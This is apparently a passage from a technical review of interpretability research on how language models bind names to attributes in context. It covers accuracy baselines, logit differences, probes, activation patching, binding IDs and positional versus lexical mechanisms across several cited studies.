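One of Dai and colleagues' job texts is about Sean, Luke and Sam. Sean dreams of becoming a builder, Luke an actor and Sam a writer. Each also has a current job, a previous job and a job he dislikes. If a question pairs Sean with "builder" and asks what goes with Luke, the right answer is "actor".

The simplest measure of recall is accuracy, the share of questions for which the right answer gets the highest logit:

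$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\Big[\arg\max_{t \in C} z_t^{(n)} = a^{(n)}\Big]$$

Here $z_t^{(n)}$ is the logit of token $t$ at the last position of question $n$, $a^{(n)}$ is the right answer, and $C$ is the set of candidates, which can be the model's whole vocabulary or only the words on the researcher's list. The bracket equals 1 when the candidate with the highest logit is the right answer and 0 otherwise.

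### What counts as chance

An accuracy figure means little until the researcher decides what a guesser would score, and that depends on what the guesser knows. The job list has 16 words, and each text uses 12 of them:

| What the guesser knows | Candidates for Luke's dream job | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| the word list | 16 | 6.3% |
| which jobs the text mentions | 12 | 8.3% |
| which jobs are Luke's | coach, actor, judge, artist | 25% |
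| which jobs are dream jobs | builder, actor, writer | 33.3% |

Accuracy on such questions has to be well above 50% before it is good evidence that the model connects jobs with people. A model that picks one of the three dream jobs at random, with no idea whose is whose, will be right a third of the time. If it also avoids repeating "builder", which the question has already used for Sean, it has only two dream jobs left and will be right half the time. An accuracy of 30% is lower than either of these, even though it is almost five times chance over the list.

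As with the countries, a wrong answer can show whether the model got the person or the relation wrong, but each kind of error also happens at some rate by chance. A model that picks at random from the 12 jobs in the text will choose another of Luke's jobs 3 times in 12, someone else's dream job 2 times in 12, and a job with both the wrong person and the wrong relation 6 times in 12.

In *Legible Failures*, the prompt pairs eight nouns with eight action words, follows them with 64 random tokens and then asks for one noun's action. The model's answer is the action word with the highest logit among 25 candidates, so chance is 1/25, or 0.04. *Legible Failures* compares its results with a stricter baseline of 1/8, or 0.125, the score a model would get by picking one of the prompt's actions at random. Pythia-410M, the smallest model tested, scored 0.109. That is nearly three times chance but below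 the stricter baseline, so it is no evidence that the model could tell which action went with which noun.

### Logit difference

Accuracy changes only when a different word comes first. To see smaller effects, researchers subtract the logit of a chosen wrong answer $r'$ from the logit of the right answer $r$:

$$LD(r, r') = z_r - z_{r'}, \qquad e^{LD(r, r')} = \frac{P(r)}{P(r')}$$

A logit difference of 2 means the model gives the right answer about 7.4 times the probability of the wrong one. The choice of wrong answer determines what the difference measures. Comparing "actor" with "writer" tests whether the model has the right person, while comparing "actor" with "coach" tests whether it has the right relation.

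Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, trust the logit difference most when measures disagree. The parts of a transformer add their outputs together, so each can raise or lower a logit by a certain amount fairly directly. But adding 2 to a logit may raise the answer's probability by one percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. Subtracting one answer's logit from the other's also cancels anything that raises both equally, such as a general expectation that the next word will be a job.

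However, the logit difference also grows when the wrong answer merely becomes less likely, so Heimersheim and Nanda recommend checking the two logits separately.

### What a probe can show

Accuracy and logit difference describe the output. A probe looks for information inside the model, in the activation at a single position and layer. A common type is a linear classifier:

$$\hat{p} = \text{softmax}(W h_i^{\ell} + b)$$

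The researcher leaves the language model unchanged and trains only $W$ and $b$, using activations with known labels. One probe might take the activation at "actor" and predict whether the job belongs to the first, second or third person. Another might take the activation at the end of the question and predict the answer. Dai and colleagues use a regression method called partial least squares to predict an entity number and a relation number together. If a probe works on new texts, the activation contains the information in a form that a simple formula can extract, but this doesn't show that the model uses it.

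A probe can learn the answers for itself, so even the claim that the information is present needs checking. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) studied probes that label words with parts of speech, such as noun or verb. For comparison, Hewitt and Liang gave each word in the vocabulary a random label that stayed the same wherever the word occurred. Grammar couldn't help predict these labels, so a probe could get them right only by recognising the word and memorising its label.

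A linear probe got 97.2% of the real labels right, but also 71.2% of the random ones. Hewitt and Liang call the difference, here 26.0 points, the probe's selectivity. A small neural network scored about the same on the real labels (97.3%) but got 92.8% of the random ones right, so its selectivity was only 4.5 points. Its high score on the real labels is therefore much weaker evidence of what the activations contain.

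Researchers test probes on words that were absent from training, because memorised labels don't help with those words. The list of 16 jobs is too short for that test, though the random pairing of jobs and people gives some protection against this problem. Dai and colleagues also fitted their regression to random labels, which shows how much of the fit could come from patterns in noise. Each activation has 4,096 numbers, enough for a regression to find such patterns if it has too few examples.

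Choosing the layer can also inflate results. If a researcher tries a probe at 40 layers and reports the best score, some of that score is luck. *Legible Failures* splits each run's 600 trials into three equal parts, using the first to fit probes, the second to choose a layer, and the third to measure the results.

They also ruled out the simpler explanation that their probe detects only which actions the prompt mentions, or which came last. They kept the eight pairs fixed and asked about each noun in turn. A probe that ignored the question would give the same answer all eight times and be right once, scoring 0.125. The actual scores ranged from 0.11 to 0.98 across the 16 models and exceeded 0.125 for all but Pythia-410M, which had shown no sign of knowing the pairs.

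### A patch, worked through

To find out whether the model uses an activation, the researcher has to change it. Take a prompt with two products: "The boot is designed in Jordan. The radio is designed in Brazil. The radio is designed in". A second prompt is identical except that the radio's country is Argentina. A model could answer this direct question by matching phrases, but the patching procedure is the same as for a question with a worked pair. It takes three runs, and the logit differences here are invented for illustration:

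1. Run the Brazil prompt and save its activations. The logit of "Brazil" minus the logit of "Argentina" is +4.
2. Run the Argentina prompt. The difference is −4.
3. Run the Argentina prompt again, but at the position of "Argentina", replace the activation after layer 15 with the one saved from "Brazil". Let the model compute everything that follows from it. The difference is now +2.

*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* divides the change caused by the patch by the whole gap between the two prompts:

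$$\text{effect} = \frac{LD_{\text{patched}} - LD_{\text{Argentina}}}{LD_{\text{Brazil}} - LD_{\text{Argentina}}} = \frac{2 - (-4)}{4 - (-4)} = 0.75$$

An effect of 1 means the patch fully restored the preference for Brazil, and 0 means it did nothing. The researcher repeats the third run for other layers and positions to map where the country matters.

Some of that map is fixed in advance. Replacing the country's activation before the first layer always gives an effect of 1, because the two prompts differ only in that word and the patch makes them identical. Replacing it after the top layer always gives 0, because no layers remain to carry it to later positions. At the last position, the effect is 0 before the first layer and 1 after the top layer. The informative layers are those in between, where the effect fades at the country and grows at the end of the prompt. *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025)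 locates this kind of range for prompts about who filled which container. For two of the three signals it examined, the critical layers for the names and objects were 12 to 19.

A patch at "Jordan" has no effect at any layer because the word comes before the change and so has the same activations in both runs. This does not show whether the model uses the boot's country, since patching only tests the effect of what differs between the two prompts. To test that, the researcher needs a pair of prompts in which the boot's country changes.

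Swapping a word in the prompt for a similar one, such as one country for another, also avoids a problem with another method, which adds random noise to the words that matter. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* compared the two methods on real facts in GPT-2 XL and found that noise produced peaks two to five times as high in the middle layers. The paper attributes this to noise putting the model into states it would never reach with ordinary text, and offers some evidence from the behaviour of attention heads.

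### What a patch can show

The patch in the worked example copies an activation from the Brazil run, which has the wanted answer, into the Argentina run, which doesn't. If the wanted answer comes back, that activation was enough to restore it in this prompt. Copying from the Argentina run into the Brazil run tests whether the model needed the original activation to keep its answer. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that these are different tests and can give conflicting results.

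If the model needs two components to work together, restoring either one alone does nothing, but damaging either one breaks the answer. If either component is enough by itself, restoring one brings the answer back, but damaging one does nothing because the other takes over. Real models have such backups. In one experiment that Heimersheim and Nanda cite, backups made up for about 70% of what the damaged component had contributed, so the component looked much less important than it was.

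Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, treat this as a general limit of patching one place at a time. A researcher who measures the effect of component B usually wants to say what B contributes to the mechanism. But the measurement was made with component A in its normal state, and B might contribute more or less if A were different. Testing this takes four runs:

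$$\Delta = [y(A', B') - y(A', B)] - [y(A, B') - y(A, B)]$$

Here $y$ is the logit difference, and the primes mark a replaced activation. The second bracket is B's ordinary patching effect, and the first is its effect when A has changed too. If $\Delta$ is near zero, B's effect is about the same whether or not A has changed. $\Delta$ will be large if one component is a backup for the other.

Single patches can miss more as the number of components grows. A cubic formula for how two components produce the output has 10 coefficients. Kadu and colleagues prove that, for an idealised linear connection between the components, single patches leave 30% of the space of coefficients undetermined. With five components, they leave 71.4% undetermined. The interaction may still be small in practice. When Kadu and colleagues ran the four-way test on two attention heads that help GPT-2 small choose between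 two people's names, changing the earlier head altered the later head's effect by a median of only 2.62% of its typical size. They call this result exploratory because their comparison with control heads was inconclusive.

A patch can also look successful when it only destroys information. If the patch at "Argentina" left the model with no preference between the two countries, the logit difference would be 0 and the formula would give an effect of 0.5, even though the model might have lost all information about the radio's country. Checking the two logits separately would reveal this, because the logit of "Brazil" would not have risen.

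When researchers shift an activation along some direction instead of replacing it, they compare the result with shifts in random directions. Dai and colleagues found that shifts along the directions that carried their entity and relation numbers sharply reduced the model's accuracy, while random shifts had little or no effect.

The comparison with a random direction shows that the model isn't simply fragile, but it is a fairly easy test to pass. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, a random direction is almost at right angles to any given one, with a typical cosine of about 1/64, so it will usually miss everything important. A harder comparison would use a direction that carries other information the model needs, such as which country the word names.

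### Information that is present but not used

In *Lagged Coupling*, Xun (2026) compared probes and interventions in six Pythia models at eight training checkpoints each. After only 1,000 training steps, a probe could read the variable of interest almost perfectly at every model size. Xun then pushed the activation along the probe's direction and compared the change in the answer's score with the change from random pushes of the same size. At 43 of the 48 checkpoints, the push had no more effect than a random one. It made the answer worse at four early checkpoints and helped at one.

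These results give strong reason not to assume that a direction a probe can read also controls the model's behaviour. They don't prove that the models ignored the variable, since a probe finds the direction that best separates its training examples and the model may use a different one. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) supports this reading. It splits activations into many separate features and finds that probes use some that affect the model's output and others that don't. Removing the features that the probe and the model shared flipped the model's output far more often than removing the same number of features that only the probe used.

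In Bogdan and Lindsey's *Slot Machines* (2026), the same information matters for some questions but not others. They gave Qwen3-32B descriptions of eight characters, each with one of 15 traits, and trained probes on the activations at the full stops. The activations at a single full stop encoded the traits of both the character being described and the previous one. The model stored these traits in separate "slots", meaning that the directions for "this character is tall" and "the previous character is tall" were nearly unrelated.

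Bogdan and Lindsey's patching experiments used short lists with one-token names and traits, such as "Alice is tall. Bob is cool." The activations on Bob's tokens encode that the previous character is tall. To test whether the model uses this information, they took a list in which Alice is funny and asked whether anyone is tall. Copying in Alice's activations from a list in which she is tall pushed the model towards "yes". Copying in Bob's activations from that list did almost nothing, although they contained the same fact about Alice.

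The result was similar when the model had to name the tall character. Bogdan and Lindsey swapped two characters' traits, so the list always included a tall character and only the pairing of characters with traits changed. The model's answer followed the activations of those two characters, not the copies stored with their neighbours.

The model does use the copies to answer some questions. When the question was who came after Alice, patching the neighbours' activations changed the answer. If Bogdan and Lindsey had tested only direct questions, they might have concluded that the model never uses what it stores about the previous character. A patch with no effect shows that the model did not rely on that activation for that question.

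They also found a task that seems to need two pairings on one token: "Alice prepares and Bob consumes food. Bob prepares and Alice consumes drinks." With two possible answers, chance is 50%, but a model that stores one pairing per token and guesses the other would get 75%. Several large models scored 75% or lower. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro did well, so the limit doesn't apply to every model.

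### When the wrong answer hides the right one

*Legible Failures* looks for unused information in questions that the model gets wrong, where that information would be most useful. It tested 16 models with between 410 million and 14 billion parameters on the noun-and-action task, and 14 of them made enough mistakes to study. On those mistakes, a probe at the last position picked the correct action 32% of the time on average, compared with the strict chance level of 12.5%. The probe's accuracy was 65% for OPT-1.3B and below chance for two of the 14 models.

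Some of the probe's successes must be luck. If it picked at random among the eight actions whenever it could not read the right one, it would need to read the answer in about 22% of mistakes to be correct in 32%. The other mistakes could have many causes, including a pairing that the model never recorded. Because the figures are averages, they don't show which mistakes belong to which group.

The researchers then tried to repair the mistakes, on a version of the task with six pairs. Whenever the probe and the model disagreed, they shifted the activation $h$ from the model's answer towards the probe's:

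$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha \lVert h \rVert \, \frac{\mu_{\text{probe}} - \mu_{\text{model}}}{\lVert \mu_{\text{probe}} - \mu_{\text{model}} \rVert}$$

Each $\mu$ is the average activation for an action, and $\alpha$, set to 0.5, controls the size of the shift. Accuracy rose in all eight models tested, by an average of 17 percentage points. Pythia-1.4B went from 32% to 75%, but DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B gained only 4 points. Random shifts of the same size corrected between 2% and 18% of mistakes. The method also made between 3% and 36% of the correct answers wrong.

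The repair shows that the probe's reading was often good enough to correct the output. It is weaker evidence that the model had the answer but didn't use it, because the shift pushes the model towards a particular word and can work whether or not the model's own computation favored that word. The probe was also trained on hundreds of solved examples of this exact task, while the model had none, which may explain part of the gap between them. When a later instruction changed the pairing, the probe did little better than chance on the model's mistakes, so the finding may be limited to facts that stay the same throughout the prompt.

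### Keeping only the questions the model gets right

Many researchers discard the prompts a model answers wrongly before they study its mechanism. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, gives the usual reason, which is that an analysis is meaningful only if the model can do the task, including on the altered prompts used for patching. In the worked example, if the model doesn't answer "Argentina" to the second prompt, the patch has no clear change to reverse.

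Filtering works well when accuracy is high, but at low accuracy it keeps many lucky guesses. Suppose a model knows 10% of the dream jobs and guesses among the three dream jobs for the rest. It will get 40% right, and three-quarters of the prompts that pass the filter will be guesses. If its accuracy is 98%, only about 1% of the prompts that pass will be guesses.

The filter also removes every case that *Legible Failures* studies. A researcher who looks only at correct answers could find a mechanism that works perfectly and never learn how often the model records a fact and then gives the wrong answer. Strong models can also make too few mistakes to analyze. Qwen2.5-14B got 97.9% right, which left about four mistakes in each set of 200 trials.

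A model may use different mechanisms for different prompts, even when it answers them all correctly. *Bucketing the Good Apples* tests for this with prompts that list ten people filling containers. The hypothesis is that the model finds the right person by their position in the list. The researchers take pairs of prompts that the model answers correctly and copy the activation at the last token position from one prompt into the other. If the first prompt asked about the third person, the model should now name the third person in the second prompt. A pair passes if this works in both directions.

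Gemma-2-2B-Instruct answered more than 98% of the prompts correctly, but only 24% of pairs passed. The researchers then searched for large groups of prompts in which nearly all pairs pass. The group they found consisted mostly of questions about the first three people or the last one, and excluded most questions about people in the middle. The hypothesis is therefore accurate at the ends of the list and poor in the middle, a difference that a single average would not show. The model still answers correctly in the middle, so it must find the person some other way there.

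The method's success rate has to be compared with the rate expected by chance. In a second experiment, the researchers looked for the part of Llama-3.1-8B's activations that represents the language spoken in a city. Only about 10% of pairs passed, and the successful groups were mostly English-speaking or Spanish-speaking cities, with success rates around 98%. When English is spoken in both cities, the expected answer is "English" before and after the patch, so a patch that does nothing would also pass. Only pairs with different languages can show that the researchers have found where the model represents the language.

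## How does a model find the attribute that the prompt gave to a name?

When a text links Alice to France and Bob to Thailand, a model needs some internal record of which country goes with which person before it can answer a question about Alice.

Feng and Steinhardt looked for this record with their capitals task. They listed single-token first names and countries whose names and capitals are all single tokens. In the prompt, each person lives in the capital city of a country. If Alice's country is France and the prompt ends with "Alice lives in the city of", the next token should be "Paris". They ran most of their experiments on LLaMA-30b.

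### Binding IDs

Feng and Steinhardt propose that the model gives each name and its attribute the same marker, which they call a binding ID. The activations for Alice and France both contain the first ID, and those for Bob and Thailand both contain the second. The IDs don't depend on which names and countries the text uses. To answer a question about Alice, the model finds the attribute whose ID matches hers.

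This system would suit a transformer, in which information flows only forwards. The activation at "Alice" can't contain anything about "France", which comes later in the prompt, but it can contain an ID that the model then also attaches to "France".

If the hypothesis is right, France's activations hold only the country and its ID, so a researcher should be able to replace them with another country's. Feng and Steinhardt call this property factorizability. Suppose another prompt begins with Carol, who lives in the capital of Italy. Italy is in the first pair, so it has the first ID. If its activations replace France's, the model should answer "Rome" for Alice and still answer "Bangkok" for Bob. These patches had the predicted effect. When Feng and Steinhardt replaced the name as well, the model linked the new name to the new country. When asked about the old name, it gave roughly equal probabilities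 to all the candidates.

They patched every layer at once and kept the activations for the rest of the text at their original values, so a new country couldn't change what the model had stored at later words. They also found that the token after a name carries some of the binding information, even when the name is a single token, so they moved both tokens together.

The hypothesis also predicts that the model matches IDs regardless of where the words are. LLaMA's attention layers handle position separately from the activations, so Feng and Steinhardt could make the model treat an activation as if it were elsewhere in the text. They gradually shifted the two names' positions until they had swapped, then did the same with the countries. If the model bound words by their location, its answers should have switched.

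Moving the names changed almost nothing. Moving the countries slightly favoured whichever came later, regardless of whom the question was about. Feng and Steinhardt treat this as a bias and correct for it by subtracting the median score for answers in each position. Their accuracy figures therefore measure whether the model scores Paris higher than usual when the question is about Alice, rather than whether Paris has the highest raw score.

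### Exchanging the IDs

The simplest way for a model to combine a country with an ID would be to add two vectors:

$$h(a, k) = f(a) + b(k)$$

Here $h(a,k)$ is the activation for attribute $a$ in pair $k$, $f(a)$ is a vector for the attribute itself, and $b(k)$ is a vector for the ID. Names have the same form, with vectors of their own. A researcher can't observe $b(k)$ alone but can estimate the difference between two IDs:

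$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}[h(a, 2)] - \mathbb{E}[h(a', 1)] = b(2) - b(1)$$

The attribute vectors cancel because both averages cover countries drawn at random from the same list. Feng and Steinhardt estimated $\Delta$ from 500 samples. Adding $\Delta$ to France's activation and subtracting it from Thailand's should exchange the two IDs and leave the countries unchanged.

The table gives the accuracy after each exchange, counting the original answer as correct:

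| Change | Question about the first name | Question about the second name |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| exchange the countries' IDs | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| exchange the names' IDs | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| exchange both | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| shift the countries in random directions | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| shift the names in random directions | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| shift both in random directions | 0.97 | 1.00 |

An accuracy near zero means that the model almost always favoured the other person's city. If the shift had only destroyed the record, the model would have had to guess between two cities, and accuracy would have been about 0.5. Exchanging both restores the answers, although each change alone reverses them. This result is even more informative, because it is what we would expect if the model only checks whether the two IDs match. The random shifts are a weaker control, since most random directions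 have little effect on anything.

IDs from one task also work in another. Feng and Steinhardt tested this on the capitals task with three pairs. They first removed the differences between the IDs, which reduced accuracy to about chance (0.33), and then added differences estimated from another task. Accuracy rose to 0.80 with IDs from sentences about people's favourite foods and to 0.71 with IDs from sentences about coloured shapes, compared with 0.88 for the capitals task's own IDs and 0.31 for random vectors. The model therefore seems to use much the same IDs for different subjects.

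The model can also use IDs that never occur naturally. Mixtures of two ID vectors, including some with negative weights, worked, but the model confused the two pairs when their IDs were too close together. This matters in longer lists, where more IDs share the same space.

*A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking* (2026) uses similar averaged estimates for prompts in which two boxes swap their contents. It warns that interventions that use them may underestimate the mechanism if the model spreads binding information over several subspaces, changes it from layer to layer or doesn't store it linearly. A failed exchange of IDs is therefore weak evidence against binding, though a successful one is good evidence for an additive ID.

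### An exception

Feng and Steinhardt found a task where the model doesn't use binding IDs. The prompt lists two options, such as "C: Negative" followed by "A: Positive", and then gives a film review. The model has to answer with the letter of the option that matches the review. LLaMA-30b couldn't do this, so they used Tulu-13b, a model fine-tuned to follow instructions.

They took a second prompt with the letters swapped and copied activations from the end of each option, such as "ative" and the space after it. These tokens are identical in the two prompts, and each option is in the same place in the list, so its binding ID should be the same too. Under the hypothesis, the patch should have had no effect, but the model's answers switched almost completely to the other letters.

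The end of the option must therefore have contained information about the letter itself. Feng and Steinhardt call this direct binding. A model could do the same in the capitals task, because the name also comes before the country there, but this word order doesn't determine which mechanism the model uses.

### Order as the content of the ID

A binding ID has to distinguish the first pair from the second, and the simplest way to do that is to number the pairs. Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, looked for such a number. Their main prompts put seven objects in seven lettered boxes, such as the coffee in Box Z and the stone in Box M, and end with "Box Z contains the". They also wrote five sets of sentences about people who sell, move or push things, using 224 one-token objects and 523 one-token names.

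They took the activation at "Z" in the question and applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of vectors varies most. In the middle layers of Llama2-7B, one direction tracked the order in which the boxes appeared in the text, with the first boxes at one end and the last at the other.

Pushing the activation along this direction changed the answer in the same order. In one example, the seven objects were coffee, stone, map, coat, string, watch and meat, and the right answer was "coffee". One step along the direction changed the answer to "stone", and two steps changed it to "map". Three steps gave "map" again, and four, five and six steps gave "string", "watch" and "meat", so "coat" was skipped. Dai and colleagues explain that each position covers a range of values, so steps of a fixed size can land in the same range twice or jump over one.

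Dai and colleagues tested whether the direction tracks the order of the boxes or the position of tokens. They put filler such as "I will find out that" before the text, which moves every box to a later position but keeps the boxes in order. The value along the direction correlated highly with the order and almost not at all with the length of the filler.

This also explains how an ID can reflect order even though Feng and Steinhardt found that position hardly matters. The model could number the pairs as it reads them and store each number in the activations. If a researcher later moved an activation, its number would move with it.

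But the direction mainly records the order in which the text mentions things, whether or not the text links them. Dai and colleagues rewrote their texts so that an object and a box still appeared in the same order but were unrelated. The values for objects and boxes remained strongly correlated, only slightly less than before. When each entity has one fact, the first object belongs in the first box, so matching by order gives the right answer. Even Feng and Steinhardt's version with "respectively" keeps the names and countries in the same order. A text that named the people in one order and their countries in the reverse order would better test whether the model had stored more than two lists in the same order.

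### Counting facts instead of names

Zhou (2026), in *The Geometry of Contextual Relations*, tested whether the model counts people or facts. In "Alice and Bob eat the apple. Carol eats the pear", Carol is the third person but belongs to the second fact. Zhou compared the activation at the end of a question about Carol with the average activation for questions about second facts and the average for questions about third facts. The activation was closer to the second-fact average in at least 96% of cases in each of three models, Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B.

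Reversing the order of the facts gave similar evidence. Changing the question from Alice to Bob shifts the activation at the end of the prompt. When Zhou put Bob's fact first, the average shift pointed almost the opposite way, with a cosine between −0.82 and −0.93 in the three models. If the model represented the question by the person's name, the order of the facts would not change the shift.

Zhou then averaged the shift over many prompts and added it to questions about new lists of four facts, with different names and foods. If the shift means "go from the first fact to the second", the model should answer with whatever the second person in the new list eats. Qwen gave the expected answer in 84% of cases, Gemma in 54% and Llama in 36%, while random vectors almost never had this effect. When Zhou used the shift from the new list itself, the rate was at least 92% in all three models. Llama's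 answers can therefore be changed this way, and its rate with the averaged shift is probably lower because the shift that its lists have in common carries only part of the information it uses to choose a fact.

Most of the foods were multi-token dishes, such as "pad see ew", and Zhou counted only complete answers as correct. An order signal therefore exists for multi-token phrases as well as single-token words.

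In lists of up to eight facts, the vectors for neighbouring positions were closer together later in the list. Facts whose vectors were close to a neighbour's were harder to select by adding a shift, and the first fact was the easiest to select. A model that had to rely on order alone would probably confuse facts in the middle of a long list.

### Three ways to find an answer

*Mixing Mechanisms* tests whether models do rely on order alone. It compares three mechanisms, which differ in the information that the model carries to the end of the prompt in order to find the answer:

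- The positional mechanism uses the pair's place in the list, such as "the second pair".
- The lexical mechanism uses the word in the question, such as "Ann", and finds the pair that contains it.
- The reflexive mechanism uses a pointer to the answer itself, such as "the place where the text says 'pie'".

Normally all three lead to the same answer, so the researchers wrote pairs of prompts that make them disagree. In the first prompt, Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea. The question is what Tim loves. In the second prompt, Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Ann loves. The researchers copied the activation at the last position from the second prompt into the first, at the last layer before the model retrieves its answer. Each mechanism predicts a different result:

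| Mechanism | What the patch carries over | Answer in the first prompt |
|---|---|---|
| positional | the second pair | jam |
| lexical | Ann | ale |
| reflexive | a pointer to "pie" | pie |
| no effect | nothing | tea |

Some questions, such as "Who loves tea?", need the reflexive mechanism. In the text, "Tim" comes before "tea", so the activation at "Tim" contains nothing about tea, and the model can't find Tim by searching for a name that carries the word "tea". Instead, as it reads the sentence, the model can copy a pointer from the activation at "Tim" to the activation at "tea". When the question mentions tea, the model picks up that pointer and follows it back to Tim.

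"Pie" is also the correct answer to the second prompt, so this result doesn't show whether the patch carried a pointer or the finished answer. The researchers therefore replaced "pie" in the second prompt with "cod", which doesn't appear in the first. If the patch carried the finished answer, the model should then have output "cod". It didn't, which suggests that the patch carried a pointer to a word that wasn't in the first prompt. The same patch one layer later did produce "cod", so the model can output a word that isn't in the prompt, and it had already retrieved the answer by that layer.

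### What happens in a long list

The researchers tested nine models with between 2 billion and 72 billion parameters, using lists of up to 20 groups of words. Most groups had three words, such as a musician, a style of music and an instrument. At the start and end of a 20-group list, the model's answer nearly always followed the positional mechanism. In the middle, that mechanism accounted for only about 20% of the answers.

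Many of the other answers came from the lexical and reflexive mechanisms. The reflexive mechanism was more important when the answer was the first word in its group, as expected from the one-way flow of information, and the lexical mechanism was more important when the answer was the last word. The model used both for words in between.

Some answers matched none of the three predictions, and most of these came from groups close to the one that the positional mechanism pointed to. A positional signal for the sixth group, for instance, also raised the scores of nearby groups, while the lexical and reflexive signals each raised the score of a single group. This fits Zhou's finding that facts later in a list are closer together in the model's activations.

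It also explains why earlier studies found such strong evidence for order. Feng and Steinhardt used two or three pairs, so almost every pair was at one end of the list. *Mixing Mechanisms* varied the length from three groups to 20 and found that the positional mechanism became less reliable in the middle as the list grew. *Bucketing the Good Apples* found the same weakness in lists of ten people.

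The 20% figure comes from tests in which the researchers made the signals conflict. In ordinary questions, all three signals agree and can reinforce one another, so the figure doesn't mean that the model ignores order in 80% of them. When the positional signal agreed with one of the other two, the model consistently gave the answer that both pointed to.

### How well the three mechanisms predict the output

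The researchers combined the mechanisms in a formula that predicts a score for each group $i$ in the list:

$$Y_i = w_{\text{pos}}\,\mathcal{N}\big(i \mid i_P, \sigma(i_P)^2\big) + w_{\text{lex}}[i_L]\,\mathbf{1}\{i = i_L\} + w_{\text{ref}}[i_R]\,\mathbf{1}\{i = i_R\}$$

Here $i_P$, $i_L$ and $i_R$ are the groups that the positional, lexical and reflexive signals point to. The first term is a bell curve centred on $i_P$, and the curve's width $\sigma$ depends on the place in the list. Each of the other two terms adds to the score of one group, by an amount that depends on where that group is.

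With 20 groups, there are $20^3 = 8{,}000$ combinations of the three indices. The researchers ran 150 patches for each combination on Gemma-2-2B-Instruct and averaged the resulting probabilities. They fitted the formula to 70% of the combinations and split the rest between validation and testing.

*Mixing Mechanisms* reports "95% agreement" between the formula's predictions and the model's real output. This means that their probability distributions had an average similarity of 0.95, where 1 means identical and 0 means no overlap. It doesn't mean that the formula gets 95% of answers right.

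A version that used only the positional mechanism and put all the probability on one group scored 0.44, while giving all 20 groups the same probability scored 0.50. This comparison understates how useful position is, because the measure heavily penalises a confident prediction that is slightly off. When the researchers kept the bell curve but removed the lexical and reflexive terms, the score was between 0.69 and 0.84, depending on which word the question asked for. Much of the improvement therefore comes from treating order as approximate, and the rest comes from the other two mechanisms.

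*Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) gives independent evidence that individual attention heads use both an item's order and its identity. The weight that a head gives to an earlier token depends on how well the query vector from the current position matches the key vector from the earlier one. Lee and colleagues gave Llama 3.1-8B lists of nine items in nine boxes and studied nine heads that attended to the correct box. They separated the contributions of order and identity to the match. Order usually took up two or three dimensions, and identity nine or ten.

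When they exchanged either part between the keys of two boxes, some of the attention moved to the other box. Exchanging both moved most of it, while exchanging random parts of the same size had almost no effect. The two parts didn't account for the whole match, so these heads probably use other information. Lee and colleagues did not look for a reflexive part, and their questions asked for the last word in each pair, where such a part should matter least.

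After finding the right pair, the model has to copy the word into its answer. He, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Late Attention Layers Alone Can Copy Entity Tokens*, studied this step in Qwen3-8B with 50 single-token and 50 two-token names. They let the last position attend to the name only within a limited range of layers. The model could name the person only when that range was in the second half of the network, where two groups of layers did most of the copying.

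They also found that attending to the name from the last position often isn't enough to produce the exact word. When they stopped the other words in the prompt from attending to the name, the model answered almost half of the time with a different version of it, such as "George" for "Orwell". A strict test of single-token answers would count this as a failure of recall, even though the model had found the right person.

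### When binding IDs emerge in training

All of these experiments use models that have already learned to bind. *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* trains new models to find out what makes them develop binding IDs. Its prompts have two entity-attribute pairs followed by one of the entities, as in "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob", where the answer is "tall". The training data uses arbitrary tokens instead of names and adjectives, with new pairs in each prompt. The main model has the same size and design as GPT-2 small, with 12 layers.

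To test for binding IDs, the researchers changed the activation at the final entity. They subtracted the average vector for entities in the first pair and added the average for entities in the second, or the reverse. If the model uses an abstract ID, it should then give the other pair's attribute. The flip rate is the share of prompts in which it does.

The flip rate was 100% when any token could be an entity in one prompt and an attribute in another. The researchers then tied more and more of the tokens to one role during training. The flip rate fell to 44% when every token had only one role.

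A model with a low flip rate may still be able to do the task by finding the earlier copy of "Bob" and taking the word after it, without using an abstract ID. In a related task, continuing an abstract pattern, models trained with fully tied tokens answered almost perfectly on prompts like those in training, yet their flip rate was close to zero. Their accuracy dropped when the test gave the tokens the opposite roles, unless the vocabulary was large.

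The 44% figure may also reflect an unusually hard test. For the pattern task, the researchers estimated vectors from prompts with the normal roles, then measured flips on prompts with the roles reversed. If they did the same for binding, some of the fall could come from testing words in roles they never had in training.

The flip rate also depended on the size of the vocabulary. It was 23% with only five tokens and at or near 100% with every larger vocabulary. Five tokens allow at most 800 prompts (20 ordered pairs of entities, 20 ordered pairs of attributes and two possible questions), so a model could memorise the answers.

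The network's design mattered less than the data. A network with only MLP layers and no attention also reached a flip rate of 100%. However, these are small models trained on a single task, and a language model learns from far more varied text.

Training data seems to affect which mechanism a model uses in other settings too. *Seeing to Generalize* (2026) used the patching method from *Mixing Mechanisms* to compare models trained only on text with models also trained on images. The text-only models relied on position, while the image-trained models mainly matched content.

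The mechanism can also change during training. Zhou examined versions of the language model OLMo-2-7B from throughout its training. After 5 billion tokens, changing the question from one about Alice to one about Bob shifted the activation in the same direction whichever fact came first, as if the model represented the question by the person's name. By 42 billion tokens, reversing the order of the facts also reversed the shift, so the model had switched to representing the question by that order. It still answered only about half of the questions correctly at that point.

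### What this means for choosing words

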